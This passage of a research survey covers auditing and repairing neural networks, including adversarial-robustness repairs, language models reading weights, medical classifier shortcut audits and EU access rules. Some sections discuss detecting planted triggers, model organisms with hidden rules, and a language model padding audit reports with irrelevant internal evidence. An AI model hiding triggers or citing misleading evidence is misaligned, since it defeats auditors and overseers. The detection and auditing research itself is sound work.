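The researchers tested it on a digit classifier, two CIFAR-10 photograph classifiers and two malware detectors. The flaw in each case was vulnerability to adversarial inputs. For one malware detector, accuracy under attack rose from 52.6% to 87.9%, and for the other from almost zero to more than 80%. These are results for the digit classifier, including attacks that the repair was not built for:

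| Repair built for | FGSM | PGD | APGD-DLR | Square | Unaltered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 5.9% | 3.5% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 97.7% |
| FGSM | 73.1% | 73.8% | 50.3% | 40.5% | 97.1% |
| APGD-DLR | 9.2% | 6.2% | 62.8% | 56.7% | 97.5% |
| SPSA | 71.2% | 72.5% | 25.2% | 27.6% | 95.9% |

FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR follow gradients, while Square and SPSA only query the model. The repair built for FGSM worked equally well against PGD, a closely related attack, but hardly helped against Square. The repair built for SPSA reached 87.5% against that attack but made the classifier more vulnerable to APGD-DLR and Square. Testing each repair only against its own attack would have missed these failures.

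The large gains against gradient attacks may be partly due to gradient masking. At the setting the researchers chose, an edited unit outputs a fixed value, so no gradient passes through it. An attack designed for the repaired network would show how much of the gain is real robustness.

The edits alone did not work well on the ResNet18 because it had too many parameters and its activity varied too much. The researchers therefore added a detector and applied the edits only to inputs it flagged as adversarial. Accuracy under FGSM then rose from 11.1% to 64.7%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 1.9 to 3.5 points, depending on the repair. An auditor would have to test the detector too, because an attack it misses reaches the unrepaired network.

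### New errors in place of old ones

You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. Unlike some earlier evaluations, they kept the images used for repair separate from the test images. They counted the wrong test decisions that each method corrected and the correct ones that it broke:

| What the method changes | Errors corrected (share of errors) | New errors (share of all test images) |
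|---|---|---|
| The whole model, by further training | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Selected units | 7.32% | 1.72% |
| Selected layers | 5.99% | 0.94% |

The two columns are percentages of different totals, which matters when a classifier is fairly accurate. If it gets 14 of every 100 images wrong, correcting 7.32% of the errors gains about one image, while introducing 1.72% new errors loses almost two. Overall accuracy fell on average for the methods that edit units or layers. Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and classifier corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 retrained or fine-tuned the whole model.

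Some repairs also damaged properties that accuracy doesn't measure. HUDD groups failing images by their internal heatmaps and retrains the model on similar images. It was among the best methods for accuracy, but it made the classifiers easier to attack in every case. You and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to the small number of failing images. 3M-DNN, the tool from *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), extends Goldberger and colleagues' approach to several layers. On a face classifier, it worsened a measure of unequal treatment between racial groups by 44%, although You and colleagues used it to repair only one part of each network, to limit computation.

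You and colleagues found that combining the outputs of the original and repaired models reduced these side effects. But the original model's faults can still influence the combined output, so a developer has to check that the repair still works when the outputs are combined.

### How to judge a repair

A tester should run a new search on a repaired classifier, because the old witnesses were built for the old weights. In the toy network, changing w to −1.6 removes every witness within 0.25 of (0.6, 0.2), so repeating the original search would suggest complete success. But the smallest budget that allows a flip rises only from 0.225 to about 0.256, and a budget of 0.3 allows the witness (0.9, 0.5). The tester should therefore vary the budget and use a different method from the one that guided the repair. If a gradient attack supplied the training examples, the tester could use a query-only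 attack or a verifier.

The tester also needs to compare the old and new decisions on inputs not used in the repair, and count both the corrections and the new errors. Overall accuracy isn't enough, since 50 corrections and 50 new errors would leave it unchanged. Separate counts for each label and each group of people can show whether the new errors are concentrated in one label or group. Even if no decision changes in a large random sample, the repair may have changed decisions on rare inputs that the sample doesn't represent.

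Finally, the tests should use the deployed system's number format, since repairs in the clinical study failed in 16-bit arithmetic because of very large weights. Minimal repairs are vulnerable to rounding for a different reason, which is that the smallest change moves the witness only just across the boundary. In the toy network, the limit for w is −5/3, where the witness's score is exactly zero and rounding can decide the label. With w = −1.6, the score is 0.02, while 16-bit rounding errors in this calculation are at most a few thousandths. A developer can ensure such a margin by requiring a minimum score in the specification, but the weights must then change more.

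## How far do findings from small networks carry to large ones?

The clinical networks had 433 parameters, while a photograph classifier can have tens of millions and a language model billions. A tool that works on a small network may fail on a large one because of the difference in size or because the task is different, such as classifying photographs instead of sets of eight named numbers. Most studies change both size and task at once, so it is hard to tell which one mattered.

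### Growing the toy network

We can separate the two by enlarging the toy network without changing what it computes. We replace each hidden unit with ten identical copies and divide the weights on their outputs by ten. The network now has 81 parameters instead of nine, but it returns the same score for every input. The witness (0.85, 0.45) therefore still works, every black-box test gives the same result, and the SHAP scores of the two inputs stay the same.

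Tools that examine units one at a time are less useful on the larger version. At the witness, h2 used to contribute −0.6 to the score, and each of its ten copies contributes −0.06. Switching off one copy raises the score only from −0.1 to −0.04, so the label is still B. A developer who tests each unit separately would conclude that none matters. Switching off two copies of h2 restores the label A, but there are 190 pairs of units to try. A verifier that doesn't detect that the copies are identical may also have to consider up to 1,024 on-off combinations for h2 instead of two. Trained networks don't contain exact copies, but Xie and colleagues did find units that compensate for one another.

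Other methods scale better. The time needed to run a classifier or compute its gradient grows roughly in proportion to the arithmetic in a single run. The number of random tests needed for a statistical guarantee doesn't depend on the network's size.

### What has worked at each size

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, applied one language model, GPT-6 Astra, to networks with between 17,253 and about 800 million weights. This is the MIT work that the clinical study followed. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated all eight of its experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on new networks. Goodfire, an interpretability company, took a different approach and split the weight matrices of a language model into simpler parts for people to study. The table compares these with the other studies:

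| Parameters | Network and study | What worked | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 433 | Clinical requests, Nusrat and Nusrat | Reading printed weights | Confirming that a sound network has no flaw |
| About 2,000 | One-layer Transformers, Kabra and colleagues | A language model trained to read weights | False alarms |
| 17,253 | Game players, Takehi and colleagues | Reading printed weights | Needs inputs with known meanings |
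| 171,664 | Simulated car, Takehi and colleagues | Editing printed weights | Length of the printed weights |
| 108,262 to 15 million | Image classifiers, Hong and colleagues | Concolic search with one number free | Solver time and number of paths |
| 2.5 to 3.8 million | CIFAR-100 classifiers, Ladner and colleagues | Proofs for small budgets | Solver time |
| 7.1 million | Character-level language models, Kundu | Calculations on the weights in Python | Identifying the training text |
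| About 25 million | ResNet50, Casper and colleagues | Synthesised images | People had to interpret the images |
| 67 million | Language model, Goodfire | Splitting the weight matrices | People have to study the parts |
| 270 million | Pairs of language models, Takehi and colleagues | Attention patterns on chosen prompts | Weights alone were not enough |
| About 800 million | Language model, Takehi and colleagues | Practice problems and Python | Needs many runs of the model |
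| 70 billion | Language models, Sheshadri and colleagues | Black-box prompts | The auditor misused internal evidence |

Reading weights as text soon becomes impractical as networks grow. Kundu measured between 2.6 and 4.6 tokens (word fragments) per printed weight, depending on the format. At that rate, the car controller takes 450,000 to 800,000 tokens, and a 15-million-parameter image classifier takes at least 39 million. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra read the printed weights of the car controller but analysed the larger, 7.2-million-parameter language models by writing Python programs.

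### From a car controller to a language model

The car controller had learned to drive into a ramp and stall there. Astra changed 6,073 of its 171,664 weights (3.5%) in a single reply, without a chance to test the edit, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path switches off once the car clears the ramp, and the trained network controls the car from there.

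Kundu set Claude a similar problem with a 4,547-weight controller for a car stuck in a valley. All five repairs worked in at least 99.9% of the test runs. However, in each one Claude wrote a textbook rule, "push in the direction of motion", into a few units, and in four of the five it cut off nearly all of the trained units. Claude had to know how to solve the task but barely needed to understand the faulty network. This kind of repair wouldn't work for an image classifier, because image classification has no textbook rule.

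Takehi and colleagues also gave Astra pairs of 270-million-parameter language models. In each pair, one model had been trained to agree with whatever answer its user suggested. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify this model from the weights alone. It succeeded on all three pairs when it could see which words each model attended to on prompts Astra wrote.

Claude did better in Kundu's version, picking the right model in all six attempts from the weights alone. For each attention head (a unit of the attention calculation that moves information between words), it worked out how strongly the head copies answer labels such as "A" or "3". It then chose the model whose later heads copied them more. Kundu lists several reasons for caution:

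- Claude received the models' vocabulary and the numbers that represent each word, which made the copying visible. Astra may not have had them.
- Half of the training questions used answer labels, so the flaw was unusually easy to see in the copying heads.
- There were only three pairs, and both attempts on a pair named the same head. Three lucky guesses in a row have a probability of one in eight.
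- None of the heads that Claude named passed a check for whether it attended much more to the user's suggestion in the flawed model. All six did when Claude could see attention patterns.

Claude also knew that exactly one model in each pair was flawed. An auditor usually has only one model, with no sound version to compare it with, and doesn't know whether it has a flaw.

### Did Astra read the weights of the largest model?

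The best-known result concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space, as it did in 93% of its answers on a mathematics test. Astra edited 0.016% of the weights and raised the score from 7.9% to 48.1%. This suggests that reading weights works on a model more than 4,000 times the size of the car controller.

However, Astra found this repair by running the model, not by reading its weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Astra saw the loops and wrote short texts with and without repetition. From these it calculated a direction in the model's activations that marks looping, then changed two layers to push against it. The paper shows that the edit is equivalent to activation steering, an existing technique. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, did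 the same job with linear programming. This changed one eighth as many weights and took a couple of calculations of about a minute each, compared with about eight hours for Astra's search.

Claude also found the loops by running the model on its first batch of practice problems. It made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely, and the score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. Kundu traced about a third of this gain to a part of the edit that only makes the model's choice of words more random, which a user can do through the sampling settings. On another language model, which seldom loops, neither Astra nor Claude found an edit that clearly helped. These results show that a language model can diagnose and repair a fault in a large model by experimenting on it, but not that an auditor could find the fault by inspecting the weights.

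### A language model trained to read weights

Kabra and colleagues train a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to read a network's weights, and call the result a weight oracle. The model receives each row of a weight matrix as one token, along with a label for the matrix. A row holds 8 or 16 numbers, so the input is about 20 to 40 times shorter than Kundu's most compact text format. Even so, they expect the approach to need too much compute beyond a few million parameters. They suggest compressing the weights, but nobody has checked whether compression would preserve the traces of a trigger.

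Depth may be as serious a problem as length. The researchers first trained the reader to predict a small Transformer's output from its weights. When it had to do a whole block of calculations at once, its accuracy stuck at 45%, the same as a reader that ignores the block's weights. It reached 99% on new networks only after the researchers split the work into five steps, with the reader handling one matrix at a time and ordinary code doing the calculations in between. These Transformers had a single layer, and a deeper network would need more steps.

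The version that looks for triggers avoids this problem because it doesn't simulate the network. It trained on about 4,400 small networks, and its answers to 13 questions about unusual patterns in the weights add up to a suspicion score. When training started from the reader that had learned to simulate networks, the chance of ranking a network with a trigger above a clean one fell from 81% to 73%. The oracle therefore seems to detect statistical traces that triggers leave in the weights, without working out what the network does. Those traces may look different in a larger network or one trained by another method, so detection rates could change even if input length were not an obstacle.

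### When the kind of network matters more

Size does not seem to have been the main difficulty in Kundu's study, where Claude had to name the task that each of several game and control networks was trained on. Claude succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on networks with 13,586 weights, but in only 13 of 40 on networks with about 1,500. The smaller networks had extra, unused inputs and outputs to disguise the task, and Claude usually named a familiar task with the same number of inputs. In the second of two versions, it was right all seven times that it noticed the unused inputs and wrong all 21 times that it did not.

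In a set of language models with 7.1 million parameters, Claude found the main attention head for copying repeated text in all 15 attempts. When asked what kind of text each of the same models had learned from, it answered "English" every time, although one of the three had learned from Python code and another from romanised Japanese. Claude could calculate the structure from the weights, but it had to guess where the data came from. This matters for finding shortcuts because most questions about them are questions about training data.

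The inputs of Takehi and colleagues' game networks had known meanings and positions. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a person could recognise most of the games from a simple heatmap of the first-layer weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested a network whose inputs were labelled only red, green and blue, and describes the language model's reading as "local arithmetic plus priors". A photograph classifier's inputs are similarly uninformative, because the same pixel can show a wheel in one picture and sky in the next. The formula that found ignored rules in the clinical networks compared the weights on named inputs, so it has no direct counterpart for photographs.

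Units deeper in an image classifier are not easy to interpret either. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate a unit. Across nine models, neither a larger network nor more training data made the units easier to interpret. Many researchers have since turned from single units to combinations of units or, as at Goodfire, to parts of the weight matrices. Ladner and Althoff's results on paraphrases show that these combinations can be unstable too.

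The fast test of the clinical networks compared nearly 400,000 answers with a written rule. For photographs, people have to supply the correct labels, so even 3,000 random tests require 3,000 human judgements. This limit does not depend on the size of the network. It also applies to repairs, because someone has to judge whether each changed decision is an improvement.

Three repairs of the clinical networks failed because their weights were too large for the usual 16-bit format. Qwen uses another 16-bit format, bfloat16, which can hold far larger numbers but keeps fewer digits. That failure would probably not occur in bfloat16, but rounding could erase a small repair. For example, if a developer changes a weight from −2 to −1.998, bfloat16 rounds it back to −2. Kundu's software therefore recorded which changes rounding had erased.

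The same weights can behave very differently in a system with different settings. An unedited Qwen model scored 7.8% on a mathematics test at one sampling temperature and 19.6% at another. An image classifier doesn't usually sample its answers, but the system around it may crop pictures, apply a threshold or send uncertain cases to a person. An auditor who tests only the network can miss a failure that one of these steps causes, or report one that a later step would catch.

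Small networks also need updates. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes a 253-parameter network that has to be adapted when the machine changes, such as when a tractor starts to steer more slowly. Language models repaired the network using simulated runs, and their controllers then steered a real tractor without human intervention. Each update makes earlier proofs and clean test results out of date, but it also gives the auditor an earlier version for comparison. *Steering language models with weight arithmetic* trains one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another away from it, then subtracts one set of weight changes from the other. It offers preliminary evidence that the resulting direction in weight space can reveal an unwanted trait emerging during training, without an input that triggers the trait.

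### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws to check a tool's results, but the training that plants a flaw may also change how easy the flaw is to find. Szablewski and colleagues (2026) gave a one-billion-parameter language model three harmless quirks, using up to seven training recipes for each. They found that interpretability tools' results depended strongly and unpredictably on the recipe.

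*How to train your model organism* examines whether damage to the model's other abilities is part of the explanation. It re-ran two tools on 19 of these models. The logit lens, which reads likely words from a middle layer, revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The study also retrained 80 models from *Pando*, the earlier comparison of auditing tools. The original training had taught them to reproduce set answers, while the new training taught them to prefer the better of two answers to the same question. Each retrained model followed the same hidden rule as before but had lost less of its ability to chat and to reason naturally in writing.

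The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in general quality measures accounted for a further 25% of the variation in the tool's improvement. Its poor results in *Pando* may therefore be partly due to damage to the models. This evidence is only correlational, and the pattern was less consistent in eight-billion-parameter models with planted clinical biases. Models with a racial bias showed more internal signs of it if they had kept more medical knowledge (correlation 0.49), but those with a gender bias showed fewer signs if they had kept more of their ability to chat (−0.40).

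A planted flaw can be harder to find than a natural one because the training that planted it damaged the model. It can also be easier to find because the model learned it unusually strongly, which Casper and colleagues suspect happened with their triggers. Nobody knows how to convert a detection rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

Researchers can at least test how much a result depends on the damage. They can mix the flawed model's weights with those of the original:

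mixed weights = (1 − q) · original weights + q · flawed weights

The model is fully flawed at q = 1 and is the original at q = 0. In one model with an age bias, lowering q to 0.8 left the bias about as frequent but brought the model's other behaviour closer to the original's. The bias became too weak for the study only at q = 0.6 or less. If a tool finds the flaw at q = 1 but not at 0.8, it may have been detecting the changes to the model's other behaviour instead of the flaw.

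Natural flaws are a more realistic test than planted ones, but these studies include few of them because someone has to discover them first. Two examples are discouraging for inspecting weights. In the clinical pilot networks, Claude missed the second flaw, which nobody had planted, and the language models found Qwen's loops by running Qwen rather than by inspecting its weights.

### What carries over and what does not

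Counterexamples carry over best from small networks to large ones. In the toy network, four inputs cover every activation pattern but still miss the error. A large ReLU network can contain the toy network as one part, with zero weights everywhere else, so covering every activation pattern doesn't guarantee a good test set, however large the network is. The example doesn't show how often large trained networks behave this way.

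The reasoning behind a sound test also applies to large networks. Re-running a witness, pasting a suspected hospital tag onto other images, and giving rival tools the same number of queries make sense for a network of any size. Warnings about a tool also carry over when the tool's own formula causes the problem. For example, guided backpropagation uses the same formula in a larger network, so its maps are likely to depend too little on what that network has learned.

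Failures caused by a lack of skill or tools are less permanent. Liu and Yang found that with a calculator, Astra could read networks it had failed on without one, and Claude succeeded on the 270-million-parameter pairs where Astra had failed. The sizes in the table should therefore not be treated as fixed limits.

Detection rates do not carry over, because they depend on the flaws, the training recipe and the auditor as well as on size. Many are imprecise even for the networks in the study. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of Takehi and colleagues' results rest on thousands of trials and others on three or four answers. Astra named the right game in all four cases, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 47% (a one-sided 95% confidence limit). The 1,024 runs of the car precisely measure how well one repaired controller drives, but they don't show how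 often Astra could repair other controllers.

Run times are also hard to predict from network size, since the verifiers did better on VGG16 than on Transformers about 2,000 times smaller. A finding that a small network has no faults transfers least of all. Even a full proof for a small network is no evidence about a larger one trained on the same data, because the two may learn different rules.

### An experiment that would test transfer

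A direct test would vary network size and input type separately. Researchers could keep the four clinical rules but present each request either as eight named numbers or as a picture of a form with the numbers filled in at varying positions. The correct answer would be known exactly in both cases. They could train networks of several sizes on each version, from about 500 parameters to tens of millions where the input allows it. Size would be the likely cause if a tool failed on large networks with both kinds of input, while input type would be the likely cause if it failed on pictures even when the network was small.

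Each combination would need several different flaws, more than one training recipe for each flaw, and as many sound networks as flawed ones. Thirty sound networks without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate is probably below about 10%. The auditors shouldn't know which networks are flawed or how many flaws each one has. Some auditors would only query the networks, and others would also use the internal tool. Both groups would have the same total time and computation. Every claimed flaw and repair would have to pass a test on the network in its final number format.

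Before testing the largest networks, the researchers would publish predictions of the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the cost, based on results from the smaller ones. Accurate predictions across several flaws and recipes would give some basis for extrapolating from small networks. The last stage would use classifiers trained on real photographs, with no planted flaws. A separate team would first search for failures with a large labelled test set and keep the results secret. This stage could measure how many of the known failures each auditor finds, but not how many failures everyone missed.

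## How have deployed classifiers been audited, and with what access?

Researchers who audit a classifier built for real use have to confirm each suspected flaw with further tests, because they have no deliberately planted flaw to check their findings against. Some of the most thorough audits have been of medical image classifiers, where doctors can judge whether a feature should matter.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

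Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined what such networks respond to. They trained replicas with the same type of design and similar data instead of testing the published networks.

The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital. Those with COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 images, most of them cropped from scientific papers. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated patients with the disease from those without it. One such difference was the style of the marker that labels the left or right side of the image.

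The researchers first tested the networks on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. Some Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but perhaps no visible signs of disease, so the researchers also tried counting only the images in which a radiologist saw signs. The gap remained. These tests, which needed only query access, suggested that the networks relied on something specific to the training sources but did not identify it.

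The researchers then made attribution maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many background images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, image edges, diaphragm and shoulders. The network might have been using these other features, but the maps could not confirm it, because a map can highlight a marker that the network ignores, as the experiments with a planted hospital tag showed.

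As a second way to find features the classifiers might be using, the researchers trained a generator to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and vice versa. The generator changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a genuine sign of disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. It learned from the images alone, so its changes show which features a classifier could use. The classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite label, so at least some of the changes affected their predictions.

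The researchers edited single features to see how each affected the network's prediction. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without it. This multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the image without the disease and divided them by about 280 for the image with it. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four had a larger effect on the image without the disease, and none did on the image with it. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

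These edits are the strongest evidence in the audit, and anyone who can query the network can repeat them. Access to the network's internals mainly helped the researchers choose what to edit. The maps led them to test the shoulder, but they had identified the markers with the generator, which did not use the classifier.

Good results at the Spanish hospitals would not have ruled out shortcuts either. Patients' positions differed between images with and without COVID-19 in both datasets, so a network could use position as a shortcut in both. A test on outside data can miss any shortcut that also works on that data.

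A follow-up study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for shortcuts in the datasets themselves. Its "detectives" are networks that each respond to one kind of difference, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate images with COVID-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A developer can run this test before training a classifier, but it finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has built a detective for.

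### Five skin-cancer classifiers

Three of the same researchers later took part in an audit of classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from similar-looking harmless growths. The method that DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used required the weights, so they could audit only the classifiers whose weights they could obtain or reproduce:

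| Classifier | Type | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | The app's installation file |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app | The app's installation file |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier | Public download |
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier | Public download |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of a competition winner | The researchers' own training |

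ModelDerm's developers declined to share the weights of their latest version because of commercial plans. The researchers audited an earlier version, a predecessor of one approved for use in Europe. The developers of other prominent classifiers also refused to share weights.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to turn a photograph into two similar counterfactuals, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant. The training uses the classifier's gradients and discourages changes that don't affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists compared the counterfactuals without knowing which was which, and described the differences in their own words or chose from a list built from earlier answers. The analysis covered 960 pairs (192 photographs for each of five classifiers), or about 24 hours of work for each dermatologist at the reported rate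 of 20 pairs in half an hour.

The most common difference was darker pigmentation in the growth itself, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. Four of the classifiers treated it the same way. ModelDerm did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, but it had not been trained on such images.

The classifiers also responded to the skin around the growth, including its hair, brown spots, texture and pinkness. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with the label "malignant". The counterfactuals could not show whether the cause was skin tone or lighting, but either could lead to worse results for people with dark skin.

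The researchers tested the effect of colour directly by shifting the tint of 20,260 images and running the classifiers again. Making images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The researchers had no reliable way to change most of the other features one at a time, so the evidence for those is weaker.

They also checked that their copies of the classifiers behaved like the originals. For Scanoma, the correlation between the two was 0.99 on 1,000 images. For Smart Skin Cancer Detection, they left out the step where the user draws a box around the growth, so their findings about the network may not hold for the whole app.

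### Recent audits without inside access

An audit can find a serious fault without access to the model's weights if the auditors know what to test. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, cite an earlier study of how surgeons' pen marks on skin affected a certified melanoma network. The marks lowered the network's specificity, the share of harmless growths it labels correctly, from 84.1% to 45.8%.

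In *Auditing Sybil*, Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2026) audited Sybil using only its outputs. Sybil is a network that predicts lung cancer risk for the next six years from one CT scan. They trained a generator to replace nodules, small growths in the lung, with healthy tissue. They then ran Sybil with every combination of a patient's nodules present or absent, and calculated a SHAP-style score for each nodule and each pair of nodules. For five nodules, this takes five replacements and 32 runs. A doctor can interpret these scores much more easily than scores for pixels.

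The method only works if Sybil responds to generated tissue as it would to real tissue. Two radiologists tried to distinguish 20 real samples from 20 generated ones and were right 57% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. However, the test was small, and a network may detect differences that a radiologist can't see. The audit found that Sybil often distinguished malignant nodules from benign ones as an expert would, but that it also responded to clinically meaningless artefacts and that its sensitivity to a nodule depended on the nodule's location.

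Rahman and colleagues tested whether audits with generated images find the features a classifier uses. Their generator has a control for each of seven features that dermatologists look for, and the audit records how a classifier's score changes as one control goes up. They trained other classifiers to recognise a single known feature, so they could check whether the audit identified it.

The audit failed the first test, which the researchers had specified in advance. One classifier was supposed to recognise a bluish-white veil, but the audit reported blood vessels and pigmentation. The test was faulty because the training images differed much more in blood vessels than in the veil. With better-matched training images, the audit found the right feature for all 16 classifiers. TCAV, which requires access to a network's internals, succeeded for 11, partly because the gradient is the same for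 every image at the layers tested in two of the network designs, so TCAV can return only 0 or 1 there.

The researchers also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, which could teach them nothing about melanoma. Under the original rule, the audit would still have identified four of them as pigmentation detectors. An auditor therefore needs to compare a real classifier's response with those of shuffled-label classifiers. In 21 melanoma classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, increasing the pigmentation control always raised the score. For the main group of six, the effect was about four times as large as for the shuffled-label classifiers. But the control also changed other features, so pigmentation may not be the only cause.

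Auditors can also find problems by reading documents and code. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports an audit of the registry entry and code repositories of each model on a hospital platform. None of the model families had reached clinical display. Before that, each had to have its defects fixed and pass a silent trial, in which a model runs on hospital data without affecting care.

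### When EU law gives access to the weights

Outside auditors often have no access to a system's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator who arrives after an incident. Scheffler (2026), in *Opening AI's black box*, quotes Danaé Metaxa, co-author of a book on AI audits, who defines them as working "without direct access to the internals of that system".

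The European Union's AI Act does provide access to a trained model, but only as a last resort. The rules for notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess some products before sale, are in Annex VII. As adopted in 2024, it gives them full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary. They can ask the provider for more tests, and must run their own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. To obtain the trained model and its relevant parameters, a notified body must:

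- need them to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems;
- have exhausted all other reasonable means of checking;
- make a reasoned request.

Laws that protect intellectual property and trade secrets still apply. Article 74 sets similar conditions for market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, but it mentions source code and not parameters. An authority can learn little about a neural network from source code alone, so it might have to use its general product-safety powers to get the parameters.

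Many classifiers will never be assessed by a notified body. Under the 2024 text, providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems assess their own compliance. However, the same right of access applies to AI systems in medical devices that already need a notified body's approval.

None of this has much practical effect yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products covered by other EU safety laws.

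The last-resort rule works for faults that queries can reveal, such as the effect of pen marks, but less well for proofs, because a verifier needs the weights from the start. A notified body could ask the provider to run the verifier and report the result, but it would have to trust that the provider used the right model.

### Evidence that other regulators accept

Aviation and medical regulators mainly ask how well a network performs and how its developers built it. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, asks applicants for results on independent test data, estimates of how well the network will generalise, and evidence that its behaviour is stable and robust. It also asks them to check the network again after converting it for the aircraft's hardware. The paper is non-binding guidance. Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks could supply some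 of the robustness evidence, but an attribution map would not.

The US Food and Drug Administration's 2025 draft guidance recommends tests on data separate from the development data, with results for different patient groups. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, note that the agency acknowledges that authorised devices often provide limited explanations.

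Credit is different because lenders have to tell rejected applicants the reasons. Lan and colleagues describe a 2023 circular in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ruled out generic reasons, so a lender that refused credit because of someone's spending had to say which behaviour was responsible. In early 2025, the bureau reported that its examiners were also looking for less discriminatory alternatives to lenders' models, and required lenders to validate how they chose the reasons. SHAP would be a risky method for this because the reason an applicant receives could depend on the choice of background data.

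### Making claims about internals checkable

Lan and colleagues want researchers to agree on guidelines for checking claims about what happens inside a network. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods made them impossible to compare. Under the proposed guidelines, researchers would publish their exact interventions, thresholds, data and code, report negative cases, and repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Lan and colleagues treat persuasive pictures without such checks as a warning sign.

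Their main example is an imaginary classifier that flags signs of a heart attack in patient descriptions. Auditors copy activations from a run on the original description into a run on an altered one, and identify the components that restore the probability of the label "urgent". When they repeat the analysis using the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of those components no longer seem to matter.

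For example, suppose the scores are 2 for "urgent", 1 for "non-urgent" and 2 for a third output. The softmax function gives "urgent" a probability of 42%. If a change lowers only the third score to 0, that probability rises to 67%, although the difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" is still 1. With only two outputs, the probability depends entirely on that difference, so this problem can't arise.

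The guidelines are still at the proposal stage, and Lan and colleagues stress that passing a checklist does not make a study correct. But an auditor can already limit each statement to what the evidence supports:

| Output | Statement a report can support | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | "Swapping this marker changes the label of this X-ray." | Both images, the model version and the number format |
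| Proof | "No change within this budget alters the label of this image." | The specification, the verifier and the proved margin |
| Attribution | "Compared with these background images, the marker has the highest score." | The background, a random-weight check and the result of editing the marker |
| Decision-path summary | "Switching off these units changes 96% of labels on this test set." | The replacement values and the result for an equally large random set |
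| Counterfactual images | "Experts saw darker pigmentation in most versions labelled malignant." | How the experts worked, and tests on dummy classifiers |

A report can cite internal evidence unrelated to its conclusions, and readers may not notice. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) had a small language model write 600 reports on passages from AI policies, using different kinds of supporting evidence. Reports written with information about another model's internal activity on the passage cited an average of 10.1 pieces of evidence, compared with 3.9 for reports written with only notes and quotations from the passage. But reviewers rated the reports with internal evidence lower for how well they tied their claims to the text (3.25 against 4.52 out of 5).

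In one condition, Yoo supplied internal evidence from the wrong case. The language model's reports still cited 9.7 pieces of evidence on average, and 39 of 60 scored at least 4 out of 5 both for correctness and for misuse of evidence. The model could get the right answer from the passage and add irrelevant citations. Only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A larger model or a human auditor might do better, but could be checked the same way. If an auditor reaches the same conclusions when given internal evidence from a different classifier, the internal evidence did not support those conclusions.

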